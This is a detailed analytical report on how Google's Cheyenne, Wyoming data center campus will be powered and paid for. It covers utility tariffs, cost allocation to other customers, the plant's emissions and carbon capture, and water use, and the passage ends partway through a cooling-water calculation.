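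The federal filing is the better source because Tallgrass wrote it to explain the sale. The air regulator had little reason to care who would own the electricity, since ownership doesn't affect emissions. Google also told Wyoming's utility regulators in August that it would buy its power from Black Hills. "Behind the meter" still reasonably describes the plant's location. Black Hills will take ownership of the power at Tallgrass's substation and deliver it to Google over dedicated lines, so most of it won't enter the wider grid.

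The difference matters because FERC regulates wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the power, while the states regulate retail sales to the final user. Wyoming's utilities generally have their own service territories, so if Tallgrass had sold directly to Google, it might have had to become a regulated utility or face a challenge from Black Hills. With Black Hills buying the power and reselling it to Google, Tallgrass and AEP need to make only wholesale sales.

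A private plant with no grid connection would have had little effect on other customers' bills, but it would also have contributed nothing to the shared network. As a retail customer, Google has to pay rates that the Wyoming Public Service Commission supervises. But it will be several times larger than all the utility's other customers combined, so even a small mistake in dividing the costs could have a large effect on their bills.

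#### The federal waiver

In its July filing, Tallgrass requested a waiver for its substation and the lines that connect it to the generators. FERC normally requires companies that own transmission lines to offer access to other generators on published terms, but it often exempts short lines that serve only particular power plants. Tallgrass was probably seeking this kind of exemption, since its substation will also handle AEP's power.

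It asked for a decision by 1 September so it could start raising money for the plant that month. It also planned to apply for permission to sell at market-based rates, which would let it negotiate prices with Black Hills instead of charging rates based on its costs. The waiver request was still pending in August, and it is unclear whether FERC has since granted it. A refusal would be more likely to delay the financing or change who owns the lines than to end the project, because Black Hills could own them instead.

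### A tariff written for Microsoft

Google will buy its power under a tariff (a utility's published list of rates and conditions) called Large Power Contract Service, or LPCS. The tariff grew out of a 2011 inquiry about supplying a large data center in Cheyenne. Black Hills' local utility, Cheyenne Light, applied for it on 1 October 2015. The state regulator, the Wyoming Public Service Commission, suspended the proposed rates while it investigated (*Suspension Order*, 2016) and scheduled a hearing for 1 June (*Notice and Order Setting Public Hearing*, 2016).

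Microsoft joined the case and told the commission that its plans for Cheyenne depended on the tariff. The commission approved it in July 2016, noting that the new load could almost double the utility's existing one. It called the tariff "the beginning of a controlled experiment" under its continuing supervision. At the time, Microsoft was the only customer that qualified, according to E&E News' *Data center or power plant?*

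The tariff was originally meant to avoid the need for new power plants. Microsoft needed backup generators for its data center anyway, and the utility could use them to support the local grid. The Google project uses the same tariff, but nearly all of its generating capacity will be new. The commission's experience with Microsoft is therefore useful evidence of how the utility divides costs, but it offers little evidence of how the tariff will work when one customer needs billions of dollars' worth of new generation.

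The tariff is open to customers with a demand of at least 13 MW, according to Bush (2024) in *Data Center Briefing*. Google's planned load is almost 140 times that minimum. One eligibility condition in Black Hills Energy's *Large Power Contract Service* (2024) concerns whether the customer has a feasible and legal alternative that it has taken substantial steps to evaluate. Without such a tariff, a utility might lose a customer that could build its own supply, so Crusoe's talk of bringing its own power may have helped the project qualify.

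#### Separate costs and separate capacity

LPCS customers are a separate class, and the utility assigns costs to each one individually. They do not pay for a share of its existing power plants and cannot rely on those plants for capacity. Cheyenne Light's 2026 resource plan, which sets out how it will supply its customers, forecasts 650 MW of peak demand from LPCS customers by 2031–2033 but leaves the capacity to meet it to separate agreements. The forecast counted only customers that already had contracts and did not include Google's 1.8 GW.

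Each LPCS customer must instead have its own capacity, equal to at least 115% of its actual peak monthly load. The minimum would be about 518 MW if Google's first building draws 450 MW, and 2.07 GW for the whole campus. Since 2024 the commission has also required LPCS customers to have their own backup generation on site.

The 115% rule protects other customers from a shortage of capacity, but not from the cost of a surplus. If Google's load peaked at only 900 MW, the rule would require just 1.04 GW, but the companies would already have built far more. Other parts of the tariff and Google's contracts have to determine who pays for the unused plants.

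### The reservation agreement

Manufacturers of large generating equipment want payment years before delivery. On 22 April 2026, Black Hills' Wyoming utility signed a generation reservation agreement so that Google could fund these payments before the two companies had a supply contract.

Black Hills reported $201 million in advances in early May and $285 million on its 30 June balance sheet. In July the two sides raised the limit to $377 million and set the agreement to mature on 31 August. The new limit is about a fifth of the $1.8 billion Black Hills later decided to spend on new gas generation.

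The advances are refundable, so Black Hills recorded them as a liability. If the agreement had ended without a supply contract, the utility would have owed Google the money while holding orders for equipment it might not need. It told investors that it would repay the advances by borrowing and, if necessary, issuing shares. Black Hills did not have to raise the cash at the start, but it still carried some of the risk. The equipment's resale value would have reduced that risk, since turbines are scarce.

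measuredai also found that the tariff did not explain how the utility should account for customer money spent on generators, or when it should return it. This matters because a utility normally earns a profit only on its own investment. If Google's money paid for part of a generator, Black Hills should not also charge Google or anyone else a return on that part.

The agreement was an interim step before a long-term contract, which Black Hills hoped to sign by the end of September. Black Hills announced the contracts on 6 October. It may have returned Google's advances or used them for the new units.

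### What did Black Hills sign in October?

The October agreements run through 2048, about 20 years after the campus is due to open. Under them, Black Hills will supply Google mainly from plants that the utility owns or has under contract. Microsoft and Meta instead get energy from the market through Black Hills and pay it a management fee, according to measuredai.

Black Hills chief executive Linn Evans had told investors on the first-quarter earnings call that the company would probably need a mix of resources for the customer, according to MarketBeat (2026). Tallgrass and AEP will provide most of the capacity, and Black Hills will build the rest for $1.8 billion.

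This investment is much more valuable to Black Hills than a management fee. Regulators let utilities charge rates that include a return on the plants they own. If shareholders provide half of the $1.8 billion and the commission allows a 10% return, Black Hills would earn about $90 million from the new units in their first full year. The profit would then decline as Google paid off the investment.

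The investment is also large for a utility of this size. Cheyenne Light had about 41,000 customers when it developed the LPCS tariff, so $1.8 billion is equivalent to almost $44,000 per customer. Black Hills says that it will recover such costs through rates specific to the large customer. If those rates don't cover the full cost, other customers could have to pay some of it.

A less direct risk is that the investment makes borrowing more expensive for Black Hills. The company's five-year capital plan was $4.7 billion before it added this project, and the new units increase that amount by about 38%. If lenders decide the company has taken on too much debt, its other customers could eventually pay higher financing costs, even if Google pays every bill for its own generators. The merger with NorthWestern reduces this risk because the combined company is larger.

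### AEP's fuel cell contract

AEP's fuel cell plant has a separate agreement with Google. AEP bought the cells in January 2026 for about $2.65 billion and expects the whole plant to cost about $4 billion (Howland, 2026, *AEP in deal to buy up to 1.6 GW*). AEP owns about 92% of the project company, Cheyenne Fuel Cell (Ehsan, 2026, *Google Is Spending $17 Billion on a Wyoming Data Center*). Because the company is outside AEP's regulated business, any losses should fall on investors, not on AEP's utility customers in other states.

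Google's 20-year contract for the plant's output is take-or-pay, so Google must pay whether or not it uses the electricity. This protects AEP and Black Hills' other customers from bearing the cost if Google's demand falls. Buyers under such contracts usually pay only for power that the seller can deliver, so Google may not have to pay in full if the plant performs badly.

#### Two buyers for the same electricity?

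AEP's contract appears to conflict with the federal filing, in which the fuel cells sell all their output to Black Hills. measuredai describes the Google contract as a commercial layer over the physical sale. Companies often use this arrangement when the law or the grid requires a utility to act as an intermediary between a generator and its customer.

The contracts could work in several ways. Black Hills could buy the power from AEP at the price Google has agreed to, then charge Google that price plus its own costs. Or Black Hills could pay AEP a lower price, and Google could pay AEP the difference. For example, if AEP's agreed price were $100 per megawatt-hour and Black Hills paid $40 of it, Google would reimburse Black Hills for the $40 through its electricity bill and pay AEP the other $60 directly, for a total of $100.

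Both versions are consistent with the contract and the filing. The second would leave less of AEP's cost in the utility's accounts, which would further separate that cost from other customers' bills.

#### If the Wyoming plan fails

AEP is also protected if the project does not go ahead in Cheyenne. Its chief financial officer said that AEP could sell the fuel cells to Google at cost plus roughly 10%. If cost includes only the original purchase price, Google would pay about $2.9 billion. Google could also install the cells elsewhere in the United States.

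These terms made it easier for AEP to order equipment before the campus was certain. They also gave Google a reason to continue the project when Crusoe left, since it would otherwise have had to use thousands of fuel cell cabinets elsewhere. The contract still has a decision milestone in December 2026, but AEP's October announcement suggests that AEP expects to continue in Cheyenne. Ehsan reports that AEP told investors to expect some earnings from the plant in 2027 and full service by December 2028.

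A delay beyond 2028 would also cost the project its federal tax credit, worth about $1.2 billion if the credit covers 30% of the full cost. The contract presumably determines whether AEP or Google would bear that loss.

### How expensive is the power?

An analyst estimates that self-supplied power for data centers costs more than $100 per megawatt-hour. At $100, Google would pay about $1.26 billion a year if the campus used 80% of its maximum consumption. None of the companies has published the actual price.

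A rough calculation for the fuel cells gives a similar figure. At 90% of full output, the plant would generate about 5.5 million megawatt-hours a year. Recovering $4 billion over 20 years at an 8% annual cost of capital would take about $407 million a year, or $74 per megawatt-hour. A 30% tax credit would reduce this to about $52. Gas might add $20, assuming a price of $3 per dekatherm, and maintenance and replacement cells perhaps another $20 to $40. The total would be roughly $90 to $110 per megawatt-hour.

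The large combined-cycle turbines should produce cheaper power if they run most of the time, but Google also has to pay for backup plants that will often stand idle, so an average near $100 for the whole portfolio is plausible. Large industrial customers in Wyoming have usually paid less. Google is probably willing to pay more because waiting several years for cheaper power would delay a $17 billion data center.

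The high price also explains why other customers care so much about keeping the costs separate. If they had to share the cost of Google's more expensive supply, their bills would rise.

### Does Google's promise cover everything?

Google's general policy is to structure its energy deals to "cover 100% of the costs of the power we use". For Wyoming, it has also promised to pay for the infrastructure its growth requires. The known contracts support much of this. In a dispute, any protection for other customers will depend on the contracts and the rates the commission approves, not on Google's public promises.

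| Cost | Who is due to pay | Remaining risk to other customers |
|---|---|---|
| AEP's fuel cells | Google, under the 20-year take-or-pay contract | Small |
| Tallgrass's turbines | Google, through Black Hills | Depends on Black Hills' obligations if Google stops buying |
| Black Hills' new gas units | Google, through its own rates | Any cost left after 2048 |
| Robinson Substation | Google, through direct funding | Small |
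| New transmission lines for large customers | The large customers, under a proposed charge | Depends on the commission's approval |
| Shared transmission lines | All customers, by their share of the load | Higher shares if Google leaves |
| Power bought in an emergency | Google, for its own use | Higher prices when everyone needs power at once |

Emergency power purchases, which worried state senator Cale Case in January, are the hardest of these costs to separate. The utility can measure how much of that power Google uses, but it is much harder to calculate how much Google's demand raised the price for everyone else. The large reserve in Google's portfolio makes a shortage that would require such purchases less likely.

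The promise does not cover gas prices. The campus will be a major new buyer of gas, and any increase in the regional price would raise costs for households that heat with gas and for other power plants that burn it. The effect may be small because the Rockies gas market is large, but no electricity tariff can make Google pay for it.

#### What other customers have paid so far

To make its case, the utility mainly cites its record with Microsoft, Meta and other data centers. Wes Ashton, its vice president for Wyoming, told Jean that "the cost-causer is the cost-payer". In June, the utility already served about 12 data center sites for roughly eight customers, and had requested only one base rate increase in ten years. Ashton also argued that data centers had paid for improvements that made the network more reliable for everyone. In an information sheet on the city of Cheyenne's website, Black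 Hills Energy promises residents "no cost shifting".

The base-rate record is encouraging but incomplete, because base rates are only part of a bill. The utility also charges for transmission, and it adjusts its charges for fuel and purchased power separately. In late 2025 it asked for transmission rates that included about 2.6 cents per kilowatt-hour for one class of industrial customer, according to the Wyoming Public Service Commission's *Public Notices*. It also asked to track some of its 2025 transmission costs so that it could seek to recover them later. The number of base-rate increases is therefore a poor measure of what customers pay, although these requests do not show that data centers caused the costs.

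Ashton said rates had "held steady" because of the data centers but could not say how much customers had saved. Jean reports that state regulators, consumer advocates and legislators have often praised the LPCS tariff. Their support carries more weight than the utility's, but it is based on experience with much smaller loads.

### The proposed transmission charge

On 19 June 2026 Cheyenne Light asked the commission to approve a new charge for large customers, the Large Customer Transmission Cost Adjustment Mechanism. It would apply to LPCS customers and to others with at least 25 MW of dedicated transmission facilities. Together they would pay the full cost of new transmission built for them, plus a share of the existing network's cost based on their load.

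The proposal would also bind each customer to a ten-year demand forecast, which it could later raise but not lower. The customer would have to provide collateral, and pay an exit fee if it left. These terms are meant to stop a company from asking for a large new line and then leaving other customers to pay for it.

Black Hills would also benefit, because it could earn a return on transmission projects while they were still under construction. Utilities argue that this lets them borrow less, but customers start paying sooner. Most of those customers would be data centers.

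How the commission counts Google's load could make a large difference. With Google at 1.8 GW and everyone else at the utility's record peak of 439 MW, Google's share of the existing network would be:

1,800 ÷ (1,800 + 439) = 80%

But most of Google's power will travel on dedicated lines. If the commission counted only the 564 MW from Black Hills' new units, which will use the wider network, Google's share would be 56%. Google could reasonably argue for this lower figure, saying it should not pay for lines it does not use. Other customers could reply that Google depends on the network for backup and should pay for that service even when it does not need it.

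#### Who joined the case?

Google asked to join the case in August. Microsoft joined as an existing customer whose transmission costs the case could affect. Two industrial companies, the explosives maker Dyno Nobel and Cheyenne Renewable Diesel, also took part and hired consultants. Both had experience with the original dispute over the LPCS tariff. Wyoming's consumer advocate, which represents ordinary customers before the commission, was reviewing the proposal.

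None of them had taken a public position on its merits by the time measuredai published its analysis in August. Google and Microsoft both want reliable power and may accept high charges, but neither is likely to want to pay for lines that mainly serve the other. The industrial companies probably don't want the utility to assign them any data center costs.

Cheyenne Light asked for a decision by 1 September and for the charge to start on 1 January 2027. It is unclear whether the commission has approved the charge.

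The federal rates that Cheyenne Light charges wholesale users of its transmission system already include a similar protection. Since 2025, those rates have excluded equipment that the utility built for a particular large retail customer, which totaled $78.8 million in the first year. The new state charge would extend the same principle to retail bills.

### What happens if Google uses less power, or leaves?

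No large customer of Cheyenne Light has yet left or substantially cut its power use, so the tariff's protections are untested. Google might do either if demand for AI computing fell, chips became more efficient, or it found cheaper power elsewhere. It would probably not abandon a finished data center, but it might use it less than planned or never complete all four buildings.

The loss would fall on different companies depending on the equipment. Google would keep paying for the fuel cells under its take-or-pay contract. The risk for Tallgrass's turbines depends on whether Google or Black Hills has promised to pay for capacity that Google does not use. Lenders would normally insist on such a promise before financing a plant worth more than $7 billion. If Black Hills made the promise without getting an equally firm one from Google, Black Hills shareholders could face the loss, and the company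 might ask regulators to let it recover some of the money from other customers.

Black Hills' own units have a different problem, because gas plants can run for much longer than the 20-year contracts. If Google pays off the full $1.8 billion by 2048, other customers could eventually benefit from a plant Google has paid for. If Black Hills instead spreads the cost evenly over 30 years, about $600 million would still be unpaid when the contracts end, or about $900 million if it spreads the cost over 40 years. Google might renew, or another data center might take its place. If neither happened, the commission would have to decide whether ordinary customers needed the plant and how much they should pay for it.

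If Google left, the remaining customers would also have to cover its share of the transmission network's cost. If Google had been paying 80%, their share would rise fivefold, from 20% to 100%. An exit fee could cover the increase for a few years, but it would have to be very large to replace Google's contribution permanently.

Google is a safer customer than most data center developers because Alphabet has enough money to honor its commitments. That protection is strongest if Alphabet or Google guarantees the contracts, because a subsidiary such as Jupiter Star Holdings might have few assets apart from the campus.

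#### Microsoft's new deals

If Google left, other data centers could replace some of its demand. In early 2026, Microsoft announced plans to buy 3,200 acres in Cheyenne, more than twice the area of the Switchgrass Industrial Park. Howland reported that the utility signed new data center deals with Microsoft in November. If Microsoft's load grows, the company could take over part of Google's share of the network and possibly some of the generating capacity.

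But the same growth would make the utility more dependent on a single industry. If demand for AI computing fell sharply, Google and Microsoft might cut back at the same time, and neither would need the other's unused power plants. Smaller customers would then have to rely on the exit fees, guarantees and long-term payments that the utility had already secured.

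## What will the plant emit, and what can be captured?

Powering the campus at its expected load would emit about 5 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, less than half the maximum the air permit allows. Google has an agreement to capture carbon dioxide from the fuel cells, and this could cut that total by about 40%. It has not announced one for the gas turbines, which will probably supply more than half of the electricity.

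The permit uses US tons of 2,000 pounds. Companies that store carbon dioxide usually count in metric tonnes, which are about 10% heavier.

### The limit in the air permit

Wyoming's permit, issued on 2 July 2026, puts the plant's potential to emit at 10.4 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, measuredai reports. This unit also counts other greenhouse gases, such as methane, according to how strongly they warm the climate. Potential to emit is a legal term for the most a plant could release if it ran at full capacity every hour of the year, within any limits in its permit. Regulators use it to decide which rules apply to a plant, not to forecast its emissions.

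The plant could not reach 10.4 million tons with the gas supply that Tallgrass is building. The new pipeline branch can carry 419,000 dekatherms a day, and burning a dekatherm of natural gas releases about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide. Even if the pipeline ran full all year, the gas would produce:

419,000 × 365 × 117 ÷ 2,000 = 8.9 million tons

Actual emissions should be much lower still, because the plant only has to generate what Google uses and many of its turbines are temporary or for backup.

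It is unclear whether the 10.4 million tons includes the fuel cells. measuredai writes that "the air permit" also caps the fuel cells at 900 MW, which suggests that one permit covers everything, but BFC Power had applied separately for the fuel cells in September 2025. At full output all year, the turbines in the July permit would emit about 9.2 million tons and 900 MW of fuel cells another 3 million. The permit's figure is closer to the turbines' emissions alone than to the combined 12.2 million tons, but it could include the fuel cells if the state limited the temporary turbines' running hours.

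### Fine particles and nitrogen dioxide

The plant is large enough to need a federal review, called Prevention of Significant Deterioration, for all nine regulated pollutants. This review applies to big new sources in places where the air already meets federal standards. The developer must use the best available pollution controls and show, with a computer model, that the air will stay within the limits. Under the Wyoming Division of Air Quality's *Chapter 06 Permitting Requirements* (2018), the state cannot approve construction until the developer has shown this.

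Tallgrass's modeled pollution levels were only just within the air quality standards. Fine particles, which can travel deep into the lungs, reached 96% of the annual standard. Nitrogen dioxide, a gas that irritates the airways, reached 99.7% of the one-hour standard, or 0.3 parts per billion below the federal limit of 100 parts per billion.

The nitrogen dioxide result, 99.7% of the limit, includes emissions from other sources and pollution already in the air, so the plant alone would contribute less. Such models also tend to assume high emissions and bad weather at the same time, so real levels will probably be lower. But the result leaves almost no room for error or for other large sources nearby. It could also complicate Tallgrass's request to replace the smaller turbines, since different turbines need new modeling.

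The permit requires Tallgrass to set up air monitors around the site within 180 days of startup and run them for at least three years. Residents will then have air measurements instead of modeled estimates, but only after Google already depends on the plant.

Almost all of the nitrogen dioxide will come from the turbines, where the heat of the flame makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine. Fuel cells have no flame, and Bloom Energy says its cells produce virtually no nitrogen or sulfur oxides. Carbon capture on the fuel cells will therefore do very little to improve local air quality.

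### How capture from fuel cells works

A gas turbine burns its fuel in far more air than the fuel needs, so only about 4% of its exhaust is carbon dioxide. The rest is mostly nitrogen and unused oxygen. A capture plant usually passes all of the exhaust through a liquid solvent that absorbs carbon dioxide, then heats the solvent to release it. The heating takes a lot of steam that could otherwise generate electricity.

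A fuel cell partly separates carbon dioxide from other gases as it runs. Its ceramic plate keeps the air's nitrogen away from the fuel, so the exhaust on the fuel side is mainly carbon dioxide, water vapor and some unused fuel. *Project Tembo*, an entry in an online directory of carbon capture projects, says the carbon dioxide is about 12 times as concentrated as in ordinary exhaust, which would make it almost half of the gas. The entry is out of date on the plant's size and opening date, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but keeping nitrogen out does make the carbon dioxide more concentrated.

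Capture from the cells would have four main steps:

1. Pipes collect the exhaust from the fuel side before it can mix with air.
2. Other equipment recovers the unused hydrogen and carbon monoxide, or burns them in pure oxygen.
3. Coolers condense the water vapor, which leaves nearly pure carbon dioxide.
4. Compressors squeeze the carbon dioxide until it is dense enough to flow through a pipeline like a liquid.

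The first step may be harder than it sounds because fuel cell cabinets normally burn their leftover fuel in the used air, which mixes the nitrogen back in. AEP would need cabinets that keep the fuel and air streams apart, and pipes running from more than 2,000 of them.

AEP has not explained how it will do this. When it announced the plant in October, it did not specify a capture technology, a capture rate, or arrangements for transport and storage, according to *AEP to Invest $4B in 702 MW Bloom Energy Fuel Cell Plant* (Williams, 2026). Three weeks later, Google named Tallgrass's storage hub as the destination, but did not specify the capture technology or rate.

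### The storage hub

Tallgrass's Eastern Wyoming Sequestration Hub already receives carbon dioxide from Nebraska through the Trailblazer pipeline, which Tallgrass converted from carrying natural gas. The hub is a compression station and does not capture carbon dioxide itself, measuredai explained in August 2026. It pushes the gas to injection wells, which carry it far underground into porous rock beneath a layer it cannot pass through. A rancher who lives opposite the station gave the depth as 10,000 to 12,000 feet.

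Wells of this kind need a Class VI permit, the federal category for long-term carbon dioxide storage. Wyoming issues these permits itself. The Wyoming Department of Environmental Quality's *Proposed UIC Permit for Tallgrass High Plains Carbon Storage* (2024) announced the hub's draft permit that August. measuredai found a state file for six wells designed to take a combined 5.1 million tonnes a year.

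The campus still lacks a connection to the hub. As of August, measuredai had seen no filing for a pipeline between them and no mention of a Laramie County power plant in the hub's records. Both sites then sending carbon dioxide to the hub were in Nebraska. The rancher replied that contractors and employees had described the data center's power plant as part of the plan all along. measuredai could not confirm this, but Google's November announcement showed that the claim was correct about the fuel cells. The connection should be one of the easier parts of the project, since Tallgrass owns the hub and told the county in January that a carbon dioxide pipeline ran near the site.

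### What has Google committed to?

Google's commitment covers the 702 MW fuel cell plant. According to a Chinese news brief, 三言科技's *谷歌将向怀俄明州数据中心投资170亿美元* (2026), the deal brings Google's total contracted capacity with carbon capture to nearly 1 GW, including Broadwing, an earlier project in Illinois. The two plants total 1.1 GW, so Google is probably counting only its share of Broadwing's output. The nearly 1 GW figure cannot include the two large turbines at Cheyenne, which would add another 1.16 GW.

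Carbon capture for those turbines is at most under study. Crusoe and Tallgrass described it as a long-term option in July 2025, and 方's account of Google's announcement mentions it only for the fuel cells. Bleizeffer's subheading, that Google "promises to capture carbon dioxide emissions", could easily suggest that the promise covers the whole campus.

Federal law no longer pushes Tallgrass toward capture either. A 2024 rule would have required new gas turbines that run most of the time to capture 90% of their carbon dioxide from 2032. The Environmental Protection Agency repealed its greenhouse gas limits for fossil fuel power plants in September 2026 (Simon and Brady, 2026, *Trump's EPA repeals pollution limits on fossil fuel power plants*).

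Even for the fuel cells, capture is not guaranteed. Williams notes that AEP calls near-zero emissions a planned objective. Neither company seems to have published a start date for capture. If the capture equipment is not ready when the plant enters full service, the fuel cells can run without it, emitting almost 2 million extra tons a year.

### How much would capture remove?

Bloom's data sheet for its Energy Server 5 gives emissions of 679 to 833 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Most of the Cheyenne cells are a newer model, but the midpoint, 756 pounds, is a reasonable estimate because it matches the amount of gas that such cells use. At 90% of full output, the plant would generate about 5.5 million megawatt-hours a year and produce:

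5.5 million × 756 ÷ 2,000 = 2.1 million tons

AEP has not published a capture rate, so the table uses Broadwing's target of 90%. It also assumes that the campus uses 80% of its maximum consumption and that the two large turbines generate all the electricity the fuel cells do not.

| | Electricity (million MWh) | Carbon dioxide produced (million tons) | Captured (million tons) | Released (million tons) |
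|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells | 5.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Gas turbines | 7.1 | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |
| **Whole campus** | **12.6** | **4.8** | **1.9** | **2.9** |

Capture would therefore cut the campus's emissions by about 39%, leaving 2.9 million tons a year. Oil & Gas Watch's *Company seeks permits for six gas power plants to run data center* (2026) compares the 5.2 million tons a year from a project in Utah to the emissions of more than a million cars and trucks. At that rate, the remaining emissions at Cheyenne would equal those of more than half a million vehicles.

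The actual figure could well be higher. The smaller turbines emit about 50% more per megawatt-hour than the large ones, so regular use of them, or of similar units at Cheyenne Prairie, would add to the total. Fuel cells also produce more carbon dioxide as they age and lose efficiency, and the compressors need electricity too.

The share of emissions captured should be higher in the early years. If the campus used only 60% of its maximum power, the fuel cells could still run almost constantly, and capture would remove about half of the emissions. As Google fills the remaining buildings, most of the extra electricity will come from turbines without capture.

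The hub should have enough storage space for the fuel cells' carbon dioxide, about 1.7 million tonnes a year, which is a third of what its wells are designed for. Capturing 90% of the whole campus's emissions would raise that to about 3.9 million tonnes a year, or 77% of the wells' design capacity, which might be too much alongside the hub's existing customers in Nebraska.

#### Leaks before the gas arrives

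None of these figures includes methane that leaks from wells, processing plants and pipelines. Methane warms the climate about 28 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. If 1% of the fuel cells' gas leaked on its way to Cheyenne, the warming effect would equal about 0.2 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, as much as the cells themselves would release after capture. Williams argues that the plant cannot count as carbon-free unless the companies report both these leaks and the actual capture rate. This is a fair objection to AEP's aim of near-zero emissions over the fuel's life cycle, because capture at the plant does not prevent leaks in the gas field.

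### Google's climate goals

Google aims to run on carbon-free energy in every hour of the day by 2030, the year the campus is due to reach its full load. Under the assumptions in the table, only 44% of the campus's electricity would come from plants with carbon capture, so the campus would miss the goal even if Google counted all of that electricity as carbon-free.

Google also wants to halve its total emissions from their 2019 level by 2030, to about 3.8 million tonnes. For 2024 it reported 11.5 million tonnes under the measure it uses for this target, up 51% since 2019. After capture, the Cheyenne campus would release about 2.6 million tonnes, more than two-thirds of what the target allows for the entire company.

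Google's reported emissions may include little of what the plant emits. The company buys enough renewable electricity each year to match its consumption, and it can count purchases elsewhere in the country against the power it uses in Wyoming. This accounting method is standard, but it doesn't change the turbines' emissions.

#### The case for the plan

Google argues that it needs power at all hours and that wind and solar cannot provide all of it. Google's *Our first carbon capture and storage project* calls gas with carbon capture "a critical source of clean firm power", alongside geothermal and nuclear energy. The company hopes its early contracts will help commercialize technologies that others can then use. KR Sridhar, Bloom's chief executive, similarly says in Axios' *AI surge gives carbon capture a new push* (2026) that big technology companies will lead in demonstrating capture and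 help it spread around the world. Bloom would benefit from this, but few other customers can afford to go first.

Bloom advertised AEP's fuel cells as emitting 34% less carbon dioxide than the power plants they would displace in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. That comparison is less useful for Cheyenne, which is outside PJM and where the fuel cells will supply new demand instead of displacing older plants.

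#### The case against it

Critics object to both the new gas plants and the public funding for carbon capture. An environmental group estimated that dozens of gas plants planned for US data centers could together emit as much greenhouse gas as Australia or France (Volcovici, 2026, *Gas plants for US data centers to be major source of climate*). If the group added up permit limits, actual emissions would be lower than its estimate, as they should be at Cheyenne. But a new gas plant can run for decades, and its owners will want to keep using it.

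*Data Centers Dirty Secrets* (2026), a report opposing the Illinois project, argues that the companies will profit from a federal tax credit for stored carbon dioxide while taxpayers bear the cost. At $85 a tonne, the credit for the Cheyenne fuel cells would be worth about $145 million a year. But the companies would earn it only for carbon dioxide they store, so they have a strong reason to make the equipment work.

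### Google's other projects and the record so far

Google had no visible gas projects before 2025, according to Cleanview's *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion* (2026). The table compares the Cheyenne plants with the three projects Cleanview describes.

| Project | Capacity | Carbon capture | Google's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheyenne fuel cells | 702 MW | Agreed, rate unpublished | Under contract |
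| Cheyenne large turbines | 1,160 MW | None agreed | Will buy the power through Black Hills |
| Broadwing, Illinois | 400 MW | About 90% | Under contract for most of the power |
| Southeast Nebraska | 1,000–3,000 MW | Proposed | No contract as of April 2026 |
| Goodnight, Texas | 933 MW | None | No contract for the gas power as of April 2026 |

Broadwing is the most useful comparison because it will use a Mitsubishi M501JAC, the same model as the two large turbines at Cheyenne. If capture works at Broadwing, Tallgrass will find it hard to argue that it is technically impossible in Wyoming, though it would still be expensive. One M501JAC is due to deliver 400 MW at Broadwing but 580 MW at Cheyenne. The energy needed for capture probably explains part of the difference, although Broadwing will also supply steam to a neighboring factory. Broadwing's developer expects to generate power from late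 2029 and start capture in early 2030.

Broadwing also has an experienced storage partner in the agricultural company Archer Daniels Midland, which has put more than 4 million tons of carbon dioxide underground at the site since 2011 (Trellis, 2025). Opponents cite a finding that the company captured only 10% to 12% of its factory's total emissions. The figure is low mainly because the company captured carbon dioxide from fermentation and not from the rest of the factory. Cheyenne would have the same limitation, because it would capture carbon dioxide from the fuel cells but not from the turbines beside them.

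Goodnight, the Texas campus that Crusoe is developing for Google, has no carbon capture planned. Its gas turbines could emit up to 4.5 million tons a year, or about 1,100 pounds per megawatt-hour at full output. That is almost 50% more per megawatt-hour than the Cheyenne fuel cells would emit before capture.

The Nebraska proposal could affect Wyoming directly, because leaked documents named Tallgrass as the company that might transport its carbon dioxide. Tallgrass denied having a partnership there. If the project went ahead and used the same hub, it could take much of the remaining space in the wells.

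In April, Axios counted at least five proposals to capture carbon dioxide from gas plants that serve data centers, including those in Illinois and Nebraska. All were still under consideration, and there is little experience with carbon capture at gas plants of any kind. Power Magazine's *Google Commits to First U.S. Gas-Fired Power Plant with Integrated CCS* describes Broadwing as the first in the country. An older gas plant in Bellingham, Massachusetts, captured carbon dioxide from part of its exhaust between 1991 and 2005 and sold it, mainly to the food industry. It captured about 330 tonnes a day. The Cheyenne fuel cells would have to capture about 14 times as much, with equipment that no one has yet used at that scale.

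## What does Laramie County gain and risk?

Laramie County's main gain will be tax revenue, because the campus will employ few people once construction ends. The campus should need little water if Google keeps to its cooling design, although the permits allow far more. The most immediate risk comes during construction, when more than 5,000 workers could need housing before most of the tax revenue arrives.

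### Water

The campus will take its water from wells, not from Cheyenne's municipal supply. The developers' seven filings with the State Engineer add up to a maximum of about 620 to 645 million gallons a year, measuredai reports. Two wells account for almost all of that. One is for construction, and the right to use it ends in 2030. The other is a permanent industrial well that can supply up to 315 million gallons a year, and its permit is the only one that lists cooling as a use.

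The developers expect to use a tiny fraction of this. They told the county in January that each data center building would fill its cooling system once, with as much water as about 20 households use in a year. After that, each building would use less water a year than three households. The table applies those figures to Google's four buildings, assuming that a household uses 110,000 gallons a year.

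| | Million gallons |
|---|---|
| Ceiling of all seven filings, per year | 620–645 |
| Ceiling of the permanent industrial well, per year | 315 |
| Ceiling of the other six filings, mainly the temporary construction well, per year | 305–330 |
| First fill of Google's four buildings, once | 9 |
| Later use by the four buildings, per year | Less than 1.3 |

After the first fill, the buildings are expected to use less than 0.5% of the water the permanent well is permitted to pump. Cowboy State Daily reports the 20-household and three-household figures as totals for the whole campus, which would make the share even smaller.

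#### Why is the ceiling so high?

A water permit limits how much its holder may pump, and developers have little reason to ask for less than they might ever need. The 315 million gallons is what a pump would deliver if it ran nonstop for a year at 600 gallons a minute, so the limit probably reflects the size of the pump, not a forecast of demand. The power plant may also need some of the water, for example to make steam.

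The gap between the permit and the household figures still matters to the neighbors, because only the permit legally limits water use. The household figures are what the developers told the commissioners. If Google later changed its cooling system, it could use far more water than those figures without exceeding the permit.

One condition partly addresses the concerns residents raised in January about damage to the Ogallala Aquifer. The permanent well may draw from only one of two deep rock formations, the Lance or the Fox Hills, and may not be open to any other. This should keep water from moving between formations through the well. But the well must pass through the shallower aquifer, so protecting the aquifer also depends on the steel and cement that seal the well.

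#### What air cooling saves and costs

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat. In an evaporative system, each gallon of water that evaporates carries away about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, and the owner has to replace the water. If the campus used 12.6 terawatt-hours of electricity a year and removed all of its heat this way, it would need:

12.6 billion ÷ 2.5 = about 5 billion gallons a year

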